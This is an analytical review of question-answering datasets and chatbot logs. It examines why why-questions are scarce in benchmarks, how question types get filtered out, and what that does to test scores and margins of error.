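*How2Everything* says in its introduction that the public logs show "similar trends" for how-to advice, but it reports "systematic skews" in its appendix, and the table shows them too. How-to advice is less than half as common in WildChat as in ChatGPT, while programming is two to three times as common in the public logs as in ChatGPT. LMSYS has about twelve times ChatGPT's share of questions about the model, perhaps because many visitors came to try out a new system.

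A count of why questions in either log would therefore mainly reflect who visited those websites. For example, health questions, a likely source of why questions, are at least four times as common in ChatGPT as in the public logs.

### Why a first-word count fits chat prompts badly

Even with a representative log, sorting messages by their first word would work poorly. Students' messages to chatbots show why. Neagu, Messer and colleagues (2026), in *How Do I ...?*, studied two groups: 41 engineering students working on fluid mechanics by themselves, and 203 computer science students doing graded programming assignments. The survey's first-word method would sort some of their messages like this:

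| Message | First-word group | What the student wants |
|---|---|---|
| explain variability in easy terms | other | an explanation |
| can you go through all steps of ... | yes/no | a worked solution |
| what do i do | what | a procedure |
| parameter vs variable | other | a comparison |
| (program code) Why does this only print the second one | other | a cause |

In the last message, the student pasted in code before asking the question, so "why" isn't the first word. Searching whole messages for "why" would find this question, but it would also match any "why" in an essay that a user pasted in for editing. Chat messages can also depend on earlier ones. A user who replies "and the other one?" to an explanation may be asking for a second reason.

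Neagu and colleagues needed two steps to find the questions. A simple filter first looked for question marks, words such as "why" and "when", and phrases such as "can I". A language model then checked the messages that the filter had not matched, and classified the request to explain variability as a question. The two steps found 943 questions from the engineering students (70% of their messages) and 5,170 from the computer science students (80%).

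Eleven language models then sorted the questions by four existing schemes, including Cao and Wang's ten question types. Procedural questions, which ask how to do something, were the most common kind in both groups. Their share was 9 to 23 percentage points higher in the graded programming work, depending on the scheme. A student with a deadline may care more about getting a program to run than about why it failed. But the groups also differed in subject and chatbot, and the engineering students could look up the solutions, so the grading may not explain the whole gap.

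Sorting questions by meaning avoids the problems of sorting by first word, but whether something counts as a why question can then depend on the scheme. One engineering student asked "but why can't you use drag force" in a calculation. Under a scheme with a category for reasons, all eleven models and all three human raters put the question in that category. Under Cao and Wang's scheme, six models classified it as procedural and five as a question about a cause, while the three raters each chose a different type.

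The procedural category can also include requests for reasons. GPT-5.1, one of the eleven models, labeled "how do i know that the particle is at y=0" as procedural, although the student seems to be asking what justifies the claim. Procedural questions were clearly common, but the students may have wanted explanations more often than the labels indicate.

### Quriosity: causal questions from search engines, Quora and chatbots

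*Quriosity* (Ceraolo, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2024; an earlier version was called *CausalQuest*) is the best comparison of what people ask in different places. It uses 4,500 questions each from search engines, the question-and-answer website Quora, and chatbots. The search questions came from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and the chatbot questions from WildChat and ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.

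Two specialists labelled 500 of the questions as causal or not and settled their disagreements. Ceraolo and colleagues then refined the instructions for GPT-4 until its labels largely matched. On the 500 questions, 93% of those that GPT-4 called causal were causal according to the specialists, and it found 85% of all the causal ones. GPT-4 labelled the full collection, and the researchers compared the result with 3,000 questions from six tests of language models, including SQuAD:

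| Source | Share of causal questions |
|---|---|
| Tests of language models | 23% |
| Search engines | 22% |
| Chatbots | 46% |
| Quora | 59% |
| All of Quriosity | 42% |

Ceraolo and colleagues emphasise that people's own questions are causal almost twice as often as test questions, but the whole difference comes from questions put to Quora and chatbots. Search questions were causal no more often than test questions. This pattern fits the idea that people save causal questions for a person or chatbot they expect to explain the answer.

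These shares are not shares of why questions, because "causal" has a much broader meaning here. The question words make this clear:

| Question word | Causal | Not causal | Causal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 635 | 12 | 98% |
| How | 2,077 | 636 | 77% |
| What | 1,383 | 2,324 | 37% |
| Where | 124 | 465 | 21% |
| Who | 144 | 723 | 17% |

In Quriosity, almost every question with "why" is causal, but these questions make up only about 11% of the causal ones. In the sample that Bondarenko and colleagues read, 59% of the causal questions contained "why". The shares probably differ mostly because Ceraolo and colleagues counted many questions about how to bring something about, such as how to fix a problem, as causal, whereas Bondarenko and colleagues focused on causes and effects that a person wants to understand. The keyword rules that found 80% of the causal questions in the earlier study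 matched only 15% of those in Quriosity.

Of the 13,500 questions, 647 (4.8%) contain the word "why". Ceraolo and colleagues don't break this figure down by source. If why questions were as common among the search questions as in the datasets they came from (1.2% in Natural Questions and 1.7% in MS MARCO), about 65 of the search questions would be why questions. The other 582 or so would be among the 9,000 questions from Quora and the chatbots, or about 6.5% of them.

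That 6.5% is more than four times the share in the search questions, so search logs probably understate how often people want to ask why. But it is well below NarrativeQA's 9.8%, and it combines questions from Quora and the chatbots. If Quora supplied most of the why questions, chatbot users might ask them hardly more often than search users do.

By the same calculation, where questions make up about 3% on Quora and the chatbots, close to the 3.5% in MS MARCO. The figures for question words don't include "when".

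In the chatbot part of Quriosity, GPT-3.5 shortened every question of more than 30 words, so some of the wording is the model's and not the user's. The researchers kept only the first question of each conversation, which excludes why questions that followed an answer. The users were also unusual, since 45% of the chatbot questions were about computer science, while programming made up only 4.2% of the conversations that Chatterji and colleagues studied. The share of causal questions among ordinary ChatGPT users may therefore be far from the 46% in this sample.

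Reddit titles give another indication of how often people ask each other why. Shi and colleagues started from 17.2 million titles that users posted in 200 popular forums in 2023. About 4.3% of the titles contained "why", and 3.9% contained it in what a language model classified as a genuine question. Many Reddit titles aren't questions, so the share of questions that ask why must be higher.

People who want an explanation don't necessarily ask why. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 online participants videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions they would ask the robot. For half of the questions, the instructions asked for ones that would require the robot to explain its behaviour. Even so, the largest category, with 21.4% of the questions, was about details of how the robot carried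 out the task.

Most research on robots that explain themselves deals with why questions, such as why a robot cleaned the bathroom but not the kitchen. Yet the participants rated why questions second-lowest in average importance among the 12 categories. They cared more about how the robot would handle difficult situations and make sure it acted correctly. Researchers in this field may therefore be giving why questions more attention than users want.

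### Models that search still learn from the older datasets

While people's questions to chatbots have become more varied, one active area of research has kept largely to datasets from before 2023. It concerns language models that can send queries to a search program, read the results and search again before they answer. *Search-R1* (2025) trained such models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to a good result. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the tests from seven datasets:

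| Dataset | Questions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Typed by Google users | Training and testing |
| HotpotQA | Written by crowdworkers to require facts from several texts | Training and testing |
| TriviaQA | Written for quizzes | Testing |
| PopQA | Made from templates and Wikidata facts, often about obscure subjects | Testing |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Combine two facts from Wikidata and Wikipedia | Testing |
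| MuSiQue | Require two to four linked facts | Testing |
| Bamboogle | Written by hand to be hard to look up directly | Testing |

Other researchers have kept this arrangement. *ParallelSearch* (2025) and *HindSearch* (2026) train on the same two datasets and test on the same seven. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) does too, with 169,615 training questions and 51,713 test questions in total. It describes its training data as consistent with that of *Search-R1* and other search agents trained by reinforcement learning. *One Policy, Any Budget* (September 2026) lists the same seven datasets.

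These papers show that this choice was still standard after a year and a half, though they don't show what share of all research relies on the older datasets. Researchers keep using those datasets partly because they can compare a new method with earlier ones only if both use the same questions. *HindSearch* keeps the training data, search program and underlying model the same for all the methods it compares.

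Only one of the seven datasets consists of spontaneous questions, and a program generated at least one of the others from templates. The standard set therefore doesn't reflect a move towards users' questions.

The combined training set also contains very few why questions. In the survey by Dzendzik and colleagues, they make up 1.2% of Natural Questions and 0.0% of HotpotQA. Unless researchers favoured why questions when combining the two datasets, the training set has at most about 2,000 of them, and probably far fewer. *PiCA* (2026), another paper on search agents, reports about 307,000 questions in the training part of Natural Questions, more than the whole combined set, so researchers must have left out a large part of it.

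*Search-R1*, *HindSearch* and other papers score answers by exact match, which suggests that they use the Natural Questions items with short answers. The 13% with only a paragraph-length answer are of little use for exact match, and they probably include many requests for an explanation.

The instructions to models also discourage explanations. The prompt that *PiCA* takes from *Search-R1* lets the model reason and search any number of times, but tells it to give the final answer "without detailed illustrations". This makes sense when a program has to check a very large number of answers during training, but it also means a model gets no credit for explaining something well.

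### SimpleQA and the rule of one indisputable answer

Some newer tests explicitly require short answers. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 factual questions that a language model must answer without a passage to consult. Each question must have a single, indisputable answer that won't change over time. SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question revision that Google researchers released in 2025, keeps the short factual format but removes duplicates and questions with unreliable answers.

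The rule excludes most why questions. An event can have several causes, and even a single cause can be described broadly or in detail. A why question could pass only if everyone agreed on one brief reason, and its writer could then usually ask for that reason with "what" or "which" instead.

The rule changes the wording of when and where questions. SimpleQA's writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", and "which city" instead of "where", because "when" and "where" leave open how exact the answer should be. About a third of the answers are still dates and about a tenth are places, so a count of first words would find few when and where questions even though the test often asks for times and places.

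Why, when and where questions are worth treating separately. Researchers can rephrase a question about a time or a place so that it has one short answer and still covers the same subject. They can rarely do this with a question about a reason without leaving out part of what the asker wanted to know.

### Scoring long answers

Other current tests accept long answers and score them against a rubric. One is PRBench, a test of professional reasoning with expert-written rubrics. *Autodata* compared several models on PRBench's 500 legal questions, using another language model to check each answer against the rubric one point at a time.

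A rubric suits why questions much better than exact match does. With a rubric that lists two causes, a grader can give partial credit for an answer that mentions only one, and can accept a reason in any wording. But each question needs its own rubric, which takes work to write. The rubrics that AI agents wrote for *Autodata* averaged 13 points for a question about computer science and 17 for one about law.

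The result also depends on which language model judges the answers. On the legal questions, GPT-5 gave the answers from the model Qwen3.5-397B an average score of 0.404, while Kimi K2.6 gave the same answers 0.358. Both judges ranked the four models in the same order, but on a harder selection of the questions they differed on which of two models was better.

Chang and colleagues built How2Bench, a test of how-to advice, partly because ChatGPT users ask for such advice so often. They used a program to extract 351,162 procedures from web pages and set aside 7,000 for the test, 500 on each of 14 topics. The model receives a goal, a list of materials and the number of steps, and writes the instructions. A judge then compares them with the original procedure and looks for a critical failure, meaning an error or omission serious enough to keep someone from reaching the goal.

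One goal is to sell a share of an apartment with several owners. The original procedure includes a 30-day wait, during which the other owners can decide to buy the share. A model left out the wait, and the judge counted this as a critical failure. When the goal was to make a clay pot as a gift, the judge did not count a different message on the pot as a critical failure.

To keep the cost down, Chang and colleagues trained a small language model to judge answers the way GPT-5 did. The small model agreed with the majority of human annotators in about 80% of cases. That is good enough to make a large test of how-to questions practical, but it leaves many individual verdicts in doubt.

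How2Bench covers only some kinds of how-to questions. It excludes procedures that depend on a particular product or organisation, and those that involve using a website, an app or a command line, because such instructions go out of date and are hard to check. It would therefore exclude "How do i run main.py", a typical question from the computer science students. As with earlier datasets, the questions researchers include depend partly on which answers they can score.

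A similar method could work for why questions. A judge could check an explanation for a false cause or a missing step, as the students who rated WikiWhy's explanations did. Deciding which omissions matter would be harder than it is for instructions, which either achieve their goal or don't, because the right amount of detail in an explanation depends on what the asker already knows.

### Questions written by language models

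Language models now write many of the questions, and unlike the templates behind bAbI, they can vary the wording freely. The mix of question types then depends on what researchers specify and which questions they keep.

DataMorgana, a tool for generating test questions, has the builder choose the mix of questions in advance. Kim and Diaz (2026) used it in *LTRR* because they needed clearly different kinds of questions to train a program that picks the best of several search methods for each question, or skips the search. They could specify the type of answer, the wording and whether the imagined user was an expert or a novice.

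Kim and Diaz's five question types were factoid, multi-aspect, comparison, complex and open-ended. They made one balanced set with all five, and four others that each had one type only in the test, to see whether the program could handle a type of question that was not in its training data. None of the types corresponds to "why", "when" or "where". A why question could be complex or open-ended, and most when and where questions would presumably be factoid.

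A builder could just as easily make "asks for a reason" one of the types and give it a fifth of the questions. With such a tool, a shortage of why questions would be a choice or an oversight, not a result of what workers found easy to write. Scoring would remain a problem, as Kim and Diaz's own results illustrate. They used two automatic measures, one of them a method that Bulian and colleagues had developed to recognise equivalent answers. The best system with a fixed search method got these scores:

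| Questions in the test | Equivalence measure | Answer correctness measure |
|---|---|---|
| All five types | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Multi-aspect only | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Comparison only | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Complex only | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Open-ended only | 0.35 | 0.58 |

Multi-aspect questions were by far the hardest by the first measure but no harder than the rest by the second. Kim and Diaz cite earlier work where the second measure agreed better with people's judgements. A researcher who used only the first measure might have concluded that the system was bad at multi-aspect questions when the problem was the scoring.

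The *Autodata* project worked the other way round. Its AI agents selected questions by difficulty, and the researchers looked at the types only afterwards. To make questions about computer science papers, the agents repeated a cycle:

1. One agent reads a paper and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric.
2. A small language model and a much larger one each try to answer it three times.
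3. A judge scores the answers. The agents keep the question only if the large model averages at least 0.65, the small one stays below 0.5, and the gap is at least 0.2.
4. If the question fails, the first agent learns why and tries again from a different angle.

An accepted question took 6.6 attempts on average. In a sample of failed attempts, 80% failed because the question was too easy for the small model. Rejecting easy questions changed what the questions were about, although nobody had asked for a particular type. First attempts were usually requests for a general summary of the paper. Later ones were mostly about algorithm steps, experimental details and numerical results, and the researchers found some of these later questions too closely tied to specific numbers.

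A language model read 200 of the finished mathematics and physics questions, proposed a list of question types, and then used the list to label 1,000 questions. Formatting errors made 313 of the labels unusable. Among the remaining 687 questions, multi-step derivations were the largest type, at 24%, and recall of a fact or definition made up 7%. Proofs and formal justifications, probably the closest of the 11 types to a why question, made up 0.6% (four questions).

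Because the list came from the questions themselves, it could include only types the agents had already produced. This method can show that proofs are rare, but it can't reveal a type that is missing altogether. DataMorgana instead guarantees a share for every type on the builder's list, but none for a type the builder didn't think of.

Neither project reports how many of its questions start with "why", "when" or "where". *Autodata* compares its questions mainly with those from a simpler automatic method, not with questions that people wrote about the same papers. So it is unclear whether language models write questions about reasons more or less often than crowdworkers do. Researchers could find out fairly easily by giving a model SQuAD's paragraphs and instructions, then counting how many of its questions start with each word.

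## What the cases share and what the scarcity does to a test score

Researchers built the datasets in the table below in very different ways, yet most have few why questions. The percentages are the shares of questions that start with each word. For TREC, they cover only the 500 original questions. CNN/Daily Mail has no question words because all its items are cloze questions.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | What the writer saw | Answer | Text | Why | When | Where |
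|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedia | School publisher | The story | Free, but programs picked a sentence | Imitation news stories | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| TREC 2000 | Search logs, partly reworded | No text | Short extract | Large document collection | 0.2% | 8% | 12% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Program | A summary point | One named entity | News | – | – | – |
| bAbI | Program | A simulated world | One word or a list | Generated stories | 3.1% | 0% | 36.9% |
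| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | The paragraph | Shortest possible extract | Wikipedia | 1.4% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers | Headline and summary points | Extract | News | 0.1% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| NarrativeQA | Crowdworkers | Plot summary | Own words | Books and film scripts | 9.8% | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| MS MARCO | Bing users | No text | Own words | Web pages | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Natural Questions | Google users | No text | Paragraph, and a short extract if possible | Wikipedia | 1.2% | 13.1% | 10.1% |
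| TyDi QA | Paid annotators | First 100 characters | Extract | Wikipedia | 0.8% | 20.5% | 4.8% |
| Cosmos QA | Crowdworkers | The paragraph | Multiple choice | Personal blogs | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

### Four places to lose a question type

Researchers can lose a question type when they choose texts, instruct question writers or filter queries, set the answer format, or decide how to score answers.

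The choice of text clearly affects the share of when questions, which are rare in most datasets based on stories. Its effect on why questions is less certain. *FQuAD* (2020) describes a French dataset that follows SQuAD's approach and also uses Wikipedia, yet 5.3% of the questions in its development set are "pourquoi" (why) questions. That is nearly four times SQuAD's 1.4%, so using an encyclopedia doesn't by itself make why questions that rare.

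NewsQA is the best evidence that instructions and filters affect which questions a dataset holds, because its question writers were told not to ask why. Such rules can also favour certain questions, as in Natural Questions, where they favoured queries that start with "who", "when" or "where".

CNN/Daily Mail is the clearest case of an answer format excluding questions. Its answers are named entities, so it can't include questions that ask for a reason. Scoring can remove questions even from a finished dataset. For example, researchers who score search agents by exact match have little use for Natural Questions items with only a paragraph-length answer.

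Why questions can become scarce without a severe loss at any single step. Suppose that 20 of every 100 questions people want to ask about a text are why questions, close to the share in INQUISITIVE, where readers asked about news stories as they read. If why questions got through each of the four steps half as often as other questions, 1.25 would remain for every 80 others, or 1.5% of the total. Nobody has measured these rates, so the match with the survey's figure is a coincidence.

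### Why the remedy differs for "why"

Selection alone can restore when and where questions, as it did for both types in Natural Questions and for when questions in MCScript2.0. This works because a time or place usually fits into a few words, so the questions suit short answers and automatic scoring.

Selecting more why questions helps only if the format allows answers that give reasons. Why questions make up at most 3.1% of each dataset in the table that requires a word, a name or the shortest possible extract as the answer. They are much more common where the answer can be a full sentence, as in NarrativeQA, or where the options state the reasons, as in Cosmos QA. *QuALITY* (2021), which introduced a multiple-choice dataset on long texts, reports 24.6% why questions but only 1.3% where and 1.0% when questions.

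This tendency has exceptions. FQuAD and BiPaR both require extracts but have far larger shares of why questions than SQuAD, so an extract can evidently give a reason if the writer is allowed to mark enough text. A free answer format doesn't guarantee why questions either, as MS MARCO shows.

### How little the overall score reveals

An overall score is a weighted average. If w is the share of why questions, A the score on them and B the score on everything else, then

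overall score = wA + (1 − w)B

Why questions make up 1.5% of the survey's pool (w = 1.5%), so a program that fails all of them but answers every other question correctly still scores 98.5%. Raising its accuracy on why questions from 0% to 60% would add 0.9 points. The same failure would lower the score by 20 points on Remedia and by 34 on Cosmos QA.

These amounts are small compared with the differences that researchers report as progress. BERT's F1 on SQuAD, for example, was 1.5 points higher than the best earlier system's. If 1.4% of the test questions were why questions, even raising the score on all of them from 0 to 100 would have added only 1.4 points.

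Researchers can look at why questions separately, but then they have few questions to go on. SQuAD's development set, which researchers use for this kind of analysis because the test set is secret, has 10,570 questions. At SQuAD's overall rate of 1.4%, about 148 of them are why questions. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 148, this gives 0.079, or about 8 percentage points either way. The next table repeats the calculation for other question words and for the 7,830 development questions of Natural Questions, again assuming an accuracy of 60% and the question shares of the whole dataset:

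| Questions | Number in SQuAD | Margin | Number in Natural Questions | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,570 | ±0.9 | 7,830 | ±1.1 |
| When | 666 | ±3.7 | 1,026 | ±3.0 |
| Where | 402 | ±4.8 | 791 | ±3.4 |
| Why | 148 | ±7.9 | 94 | ±9.9 |

The margin of error for why questions in Natural Questions may be even wider. Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the dataset's questions. If that rate also holds for why questions, about 46 of the 94 have a long answer, and the margin of error on those is 14 points.

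The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same article may not be. A program that misreads an article is likely to get several of its questions wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such groups can more than triple the standard error, which the formula multiplies by 1.96. Rajpurkar and colleagues drew SQuAD's development questions from 48 articles, an average of about three why questions per article, so the increase here would probably be smaller.

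*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual margin-of-error formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies that formula for large samples. At 60% accuracy on 94 questions, the problem is minor. The usual formula gives a range of 50.1% to 69.9%, and another method, the Wilson interval, gives 49.9% to 69.3%. But if a program gets all 94 right, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, even though 94 correct answers can't prove that the program never fails. The Wilson interval then runs from 96% to 100%. The problem becomes more important as models improve and their scores approach 100%.

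A researcher needs about 1,000 why questions to measure an accuracy of 60% on them to within 3 points. A test with SQuAD's mix of question types would have to contain about 73,000 questions to include that many.

### Published results by question word

In the early years of SQuAD, researchers repeatedly found that neural networks did best on "when" questions and worst on "why" questions. Wang and Jiang (2016), in *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer*, reported this for their own networks, and *Dynamic Coattention Networks For Question Answering* (2016) reported it for its own network and others. *A Fully Attention-Based Information Retriever* (2018) also found that two networks did best on "when" questions. Wang and Jiang suggest that time expressions are easy to recognise, whereas the answer to a "why" question can be almost any kind of phrase.

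The most useful figures come from Liu (2019), in *Conditioning LSTM Decoder and Bi-directional Attention Based Question Answering System*, because they include both standard scores. Liu, an engineer at Uber who was also studying at Stanford, tested a network on 10,391 SQuAD questions:

| Question word | F1 | Exact match | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 83.1 | 77.5 | 6 |
| Who | 76.4 | 70.5 | 6 |
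| Which | 74.4 | 65.7 | 9 |
| How | 74.2 | 65.2 | 9 |
| Where | 73.3 | 63.8 | 10 |
| What | 72.1 | 62.0 | 10 |
| Why | 65.7 | 41.4 | 24 |
| All | 73.8 | 64.5 | 9 |

Why questions score 23 points below the overall exact match, a gap far larger than chance could explain with about 145 questions. But they usually make up so small a share of SQuAD that leaving them out would raise the overall exact match by only about 0.3 points.

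On F1 they are only 8 points below the overall score, which is roughly the margin of error. So the network often picked words from the right part of the passage but not the exact stretch in the answer key. In an example from Wang and Jiang, the question is "Why did Tesla go to Karlovac?" and the reference answer is "attend school at the Higher Real Gymnasium". Their network included the word "to" before "attend". This perfectly good answer scores 0 on exact match and 0.92 on F1.

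Longer answers offer more chances for such mismatches. Wang and Jiang's network scored about 67% on exact match and 72% on F1 when the answer was a single word, but only about 30% and 55% when it was longer than nine words. Some of the apparent difficulty of why questions therefore comes from how SQuAD scores long answers.

A shortage of training examples may also contribute. At most about 1% of answers in the Japanese dataset JaQuAD give a cause, and *JaQuAD* (2022) attributes weak results on these answers to the lack of training data. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Riloff and Thelen wrote Quarc's rules by hand and it still did much worse on why questions than on when questions.

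Language models later showed a similar weakness. *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Question Answering System* (2023) reports lower scores on why and how questions than on other questions in both versions of SQuAD. Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Question*, compared six general language models, including GPT-4 Turbo, with three small models trained on SQuAD 2.0. All nine did relatively worse on why questions, but their scores otherwise varied little by question word.

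Fischer and colleagues suggest that the models may have had trouble reasoning about causes, but the overall results are a reason to be cautious about that explanation. RoBERTa, a small model trained on SQuAD 2.0, had an F1 of 82.4, while GPT-4 Turbo had 59.6. The gap partly reflects how well each model recognised unanswerable questions and matched the expected wording. These models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models explain causes.

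Other tests don't show the same order of difficulty. *QuALITY* found that its measure of difficulty didn't vary by question type. Its questions are multiple choice, so nobody has to decide where an answer starts and ends. *RECKON* (2025), which tested language models' factual knowledge, found that they did worst on who and where questions. A model that answers from memory must have learned the name, which a program given a passage can find there.

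*TWEETQA* (2019), which used questions about tweets, again found that who and where questions were the easiest for three neural networks. It also reported that people who wrote why questions tended to copy words from the tweet, which may have helped a program that matches words.

### Starting from what a reader must grasp

Dunietz and colleagues think researchers should choose questions by content. They object to the habit of choosing questions that programs often get wrong, which they compare to training as a sprinter by trying whatever gym exercises look difficult. Some will help, but they may not cover what a sprinter needs.

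Dunietz and colleagues propose instead that researchers choose a class of texts that matters for real uses, list what a reader has to understand in any such text, and write questions that cover the whole list, including points that people find obvious. They start with stories because many practical documents tell one. A legal aid program, for example, would have to follow a client's account of events to judge whether a lawsuit is worthwhile.

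Research on human readers provides the list for stories:

- **Place:** where people and things are as the story proceeds, and where events happen.
- **Time:** what happens, in what order, and how long each state of affairs lasts.
- **Causes:** how one event or condition brings about another.
- **Motives:** how beliefs, desires and emotions lead people to act.

Sugawara and colleagues draw on the same line of psychology. They describe comprehension as building a mental model of a situation, organised by time, space, causes, intentions and objects.

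Dunietz and colleagues also propose a way to define a complete answer to a why question. They treat each such question as a comparison. In their story about the dog Rover, the question is why he ran inside rather than staying out in the rain. The answer is that running inside gets Rover out of the rain, and he prefers to be dry. Each step in this chain may need its own explanation, until the chain reaches general knowledge, such as the fact that most dogs dislike rain.

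Annotators may stop at different points in the chain. Dunietz and colleagues suggest combining the annotators' answers into a rubric that gives more weight to points that more of them mention. In a trial with 12 stories, five annotators mostly gave similar causes but divided the chains into steps differently.

To test a program, the researchers wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, a dataset of English exams. Most came in pairs that asked for the same information in different words. They gave the questions to XLNet, a language model from 2019 that scored 82% on RACE's own questions, and to two colleagues:

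| Questions about | XLNet | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and time | 33% | 93% | 20% |
| Causes and motives | 38% | 97% | 13% |
| All | 37% | 96% | 15% |

XLNet got every version of a question right in only 20% of the groups, while people did so in 93%. The difference between 82% and 37% supports the claim that an exam score can hide large gaps in understanding. But the researchers wrote the wrong options to mislead programs, and two stories are a very small sample. The results also can't show whether questions on causes and motives were harder for XLNet than questions on place and time. The two scores differ by only 5 points, and the margins of error are about 8 and 12 points because there were only about 143 questions of the first kind and 58 of the second.

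### Which mix of questions is right

One objection to simply adding why questions is that a question's first word is a poor guide to its difficulty. Sugawara and colleagues use a story in which a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother is asleep, and eventually reaches a forest. A program might answer "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" just by looking for a place, though the question seems to require following the story. "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" starts with the most common question word, yet it requires the reader to imagine different events. Why questions can also be easy, as those in bAbI are.

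This is a good objection to using the number of why questions to measure how demanding a test is. It is weaker against Dunietz and colleagues, who want to cover what a reader should understand, whether or not it is hard. Counting questions by their first word can also miss questions about motives. One of their suggested questions, "What goal is Rover pursuing by running inside rather than staying put?", is about a motive but would count as a what question.

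Another objection is that a test for search engines should match what searchers ask. Dunietz and colleagues accept this and call answering common queries valuable in its own right. If 1.7% of a search engine's questions start with "why", a program that fails all of them should lose only a little of its score. The argument is weaker for a general assistant because, as Rogers and colleagues point out, people avoid asking a search engine questions they expect it to handle badly.

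Giving each question word an equal share of a test is no less arbitrary than any other split. Remedia's equal shares came from a teaching exercise on five question words. In the test by Dunietz and colleagues, 71% of the questions are about causes and motives. This is because the test has a question for each statement an annotator wrote about the stories, and describing a causal chain takes many statements.

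Even equal weights may not reveal a weakness. If each of the seven question words in Liu's results counted equally, F1 would rise slightly, from 73.8 to 74.2, and exact match would fall from 64.5 to 63.7. The low score on why questions would count for more, but so would the high score on when questions.

Separate scores avoid this problem if the test has enough questions of each type. A test maker could include 1,000 why questions, report the score on them, and still weight them at 1.7% in an overall score meant to represent search. Researchers would then have both a realistic average and a reliable measurement of a rare type. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error with each score, which would also show readers how much to trust a result for a single question word.

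Dzendzik and colleagues make the more modest request that dataset makers report how often each question word occurs, along with basic figures such as vocabulary size and the average length of passages, questions and answers. This would take very little work and would let researchers compare datasets and see their likely limits before using them. The survey covers 60 datasets but cites only eight papers that already gave a breakdown by first word. Such a breakdown for NewsQA would have shown the 0.1% at once, though readers would still have needed the instructions in the appendix to learn the reason.
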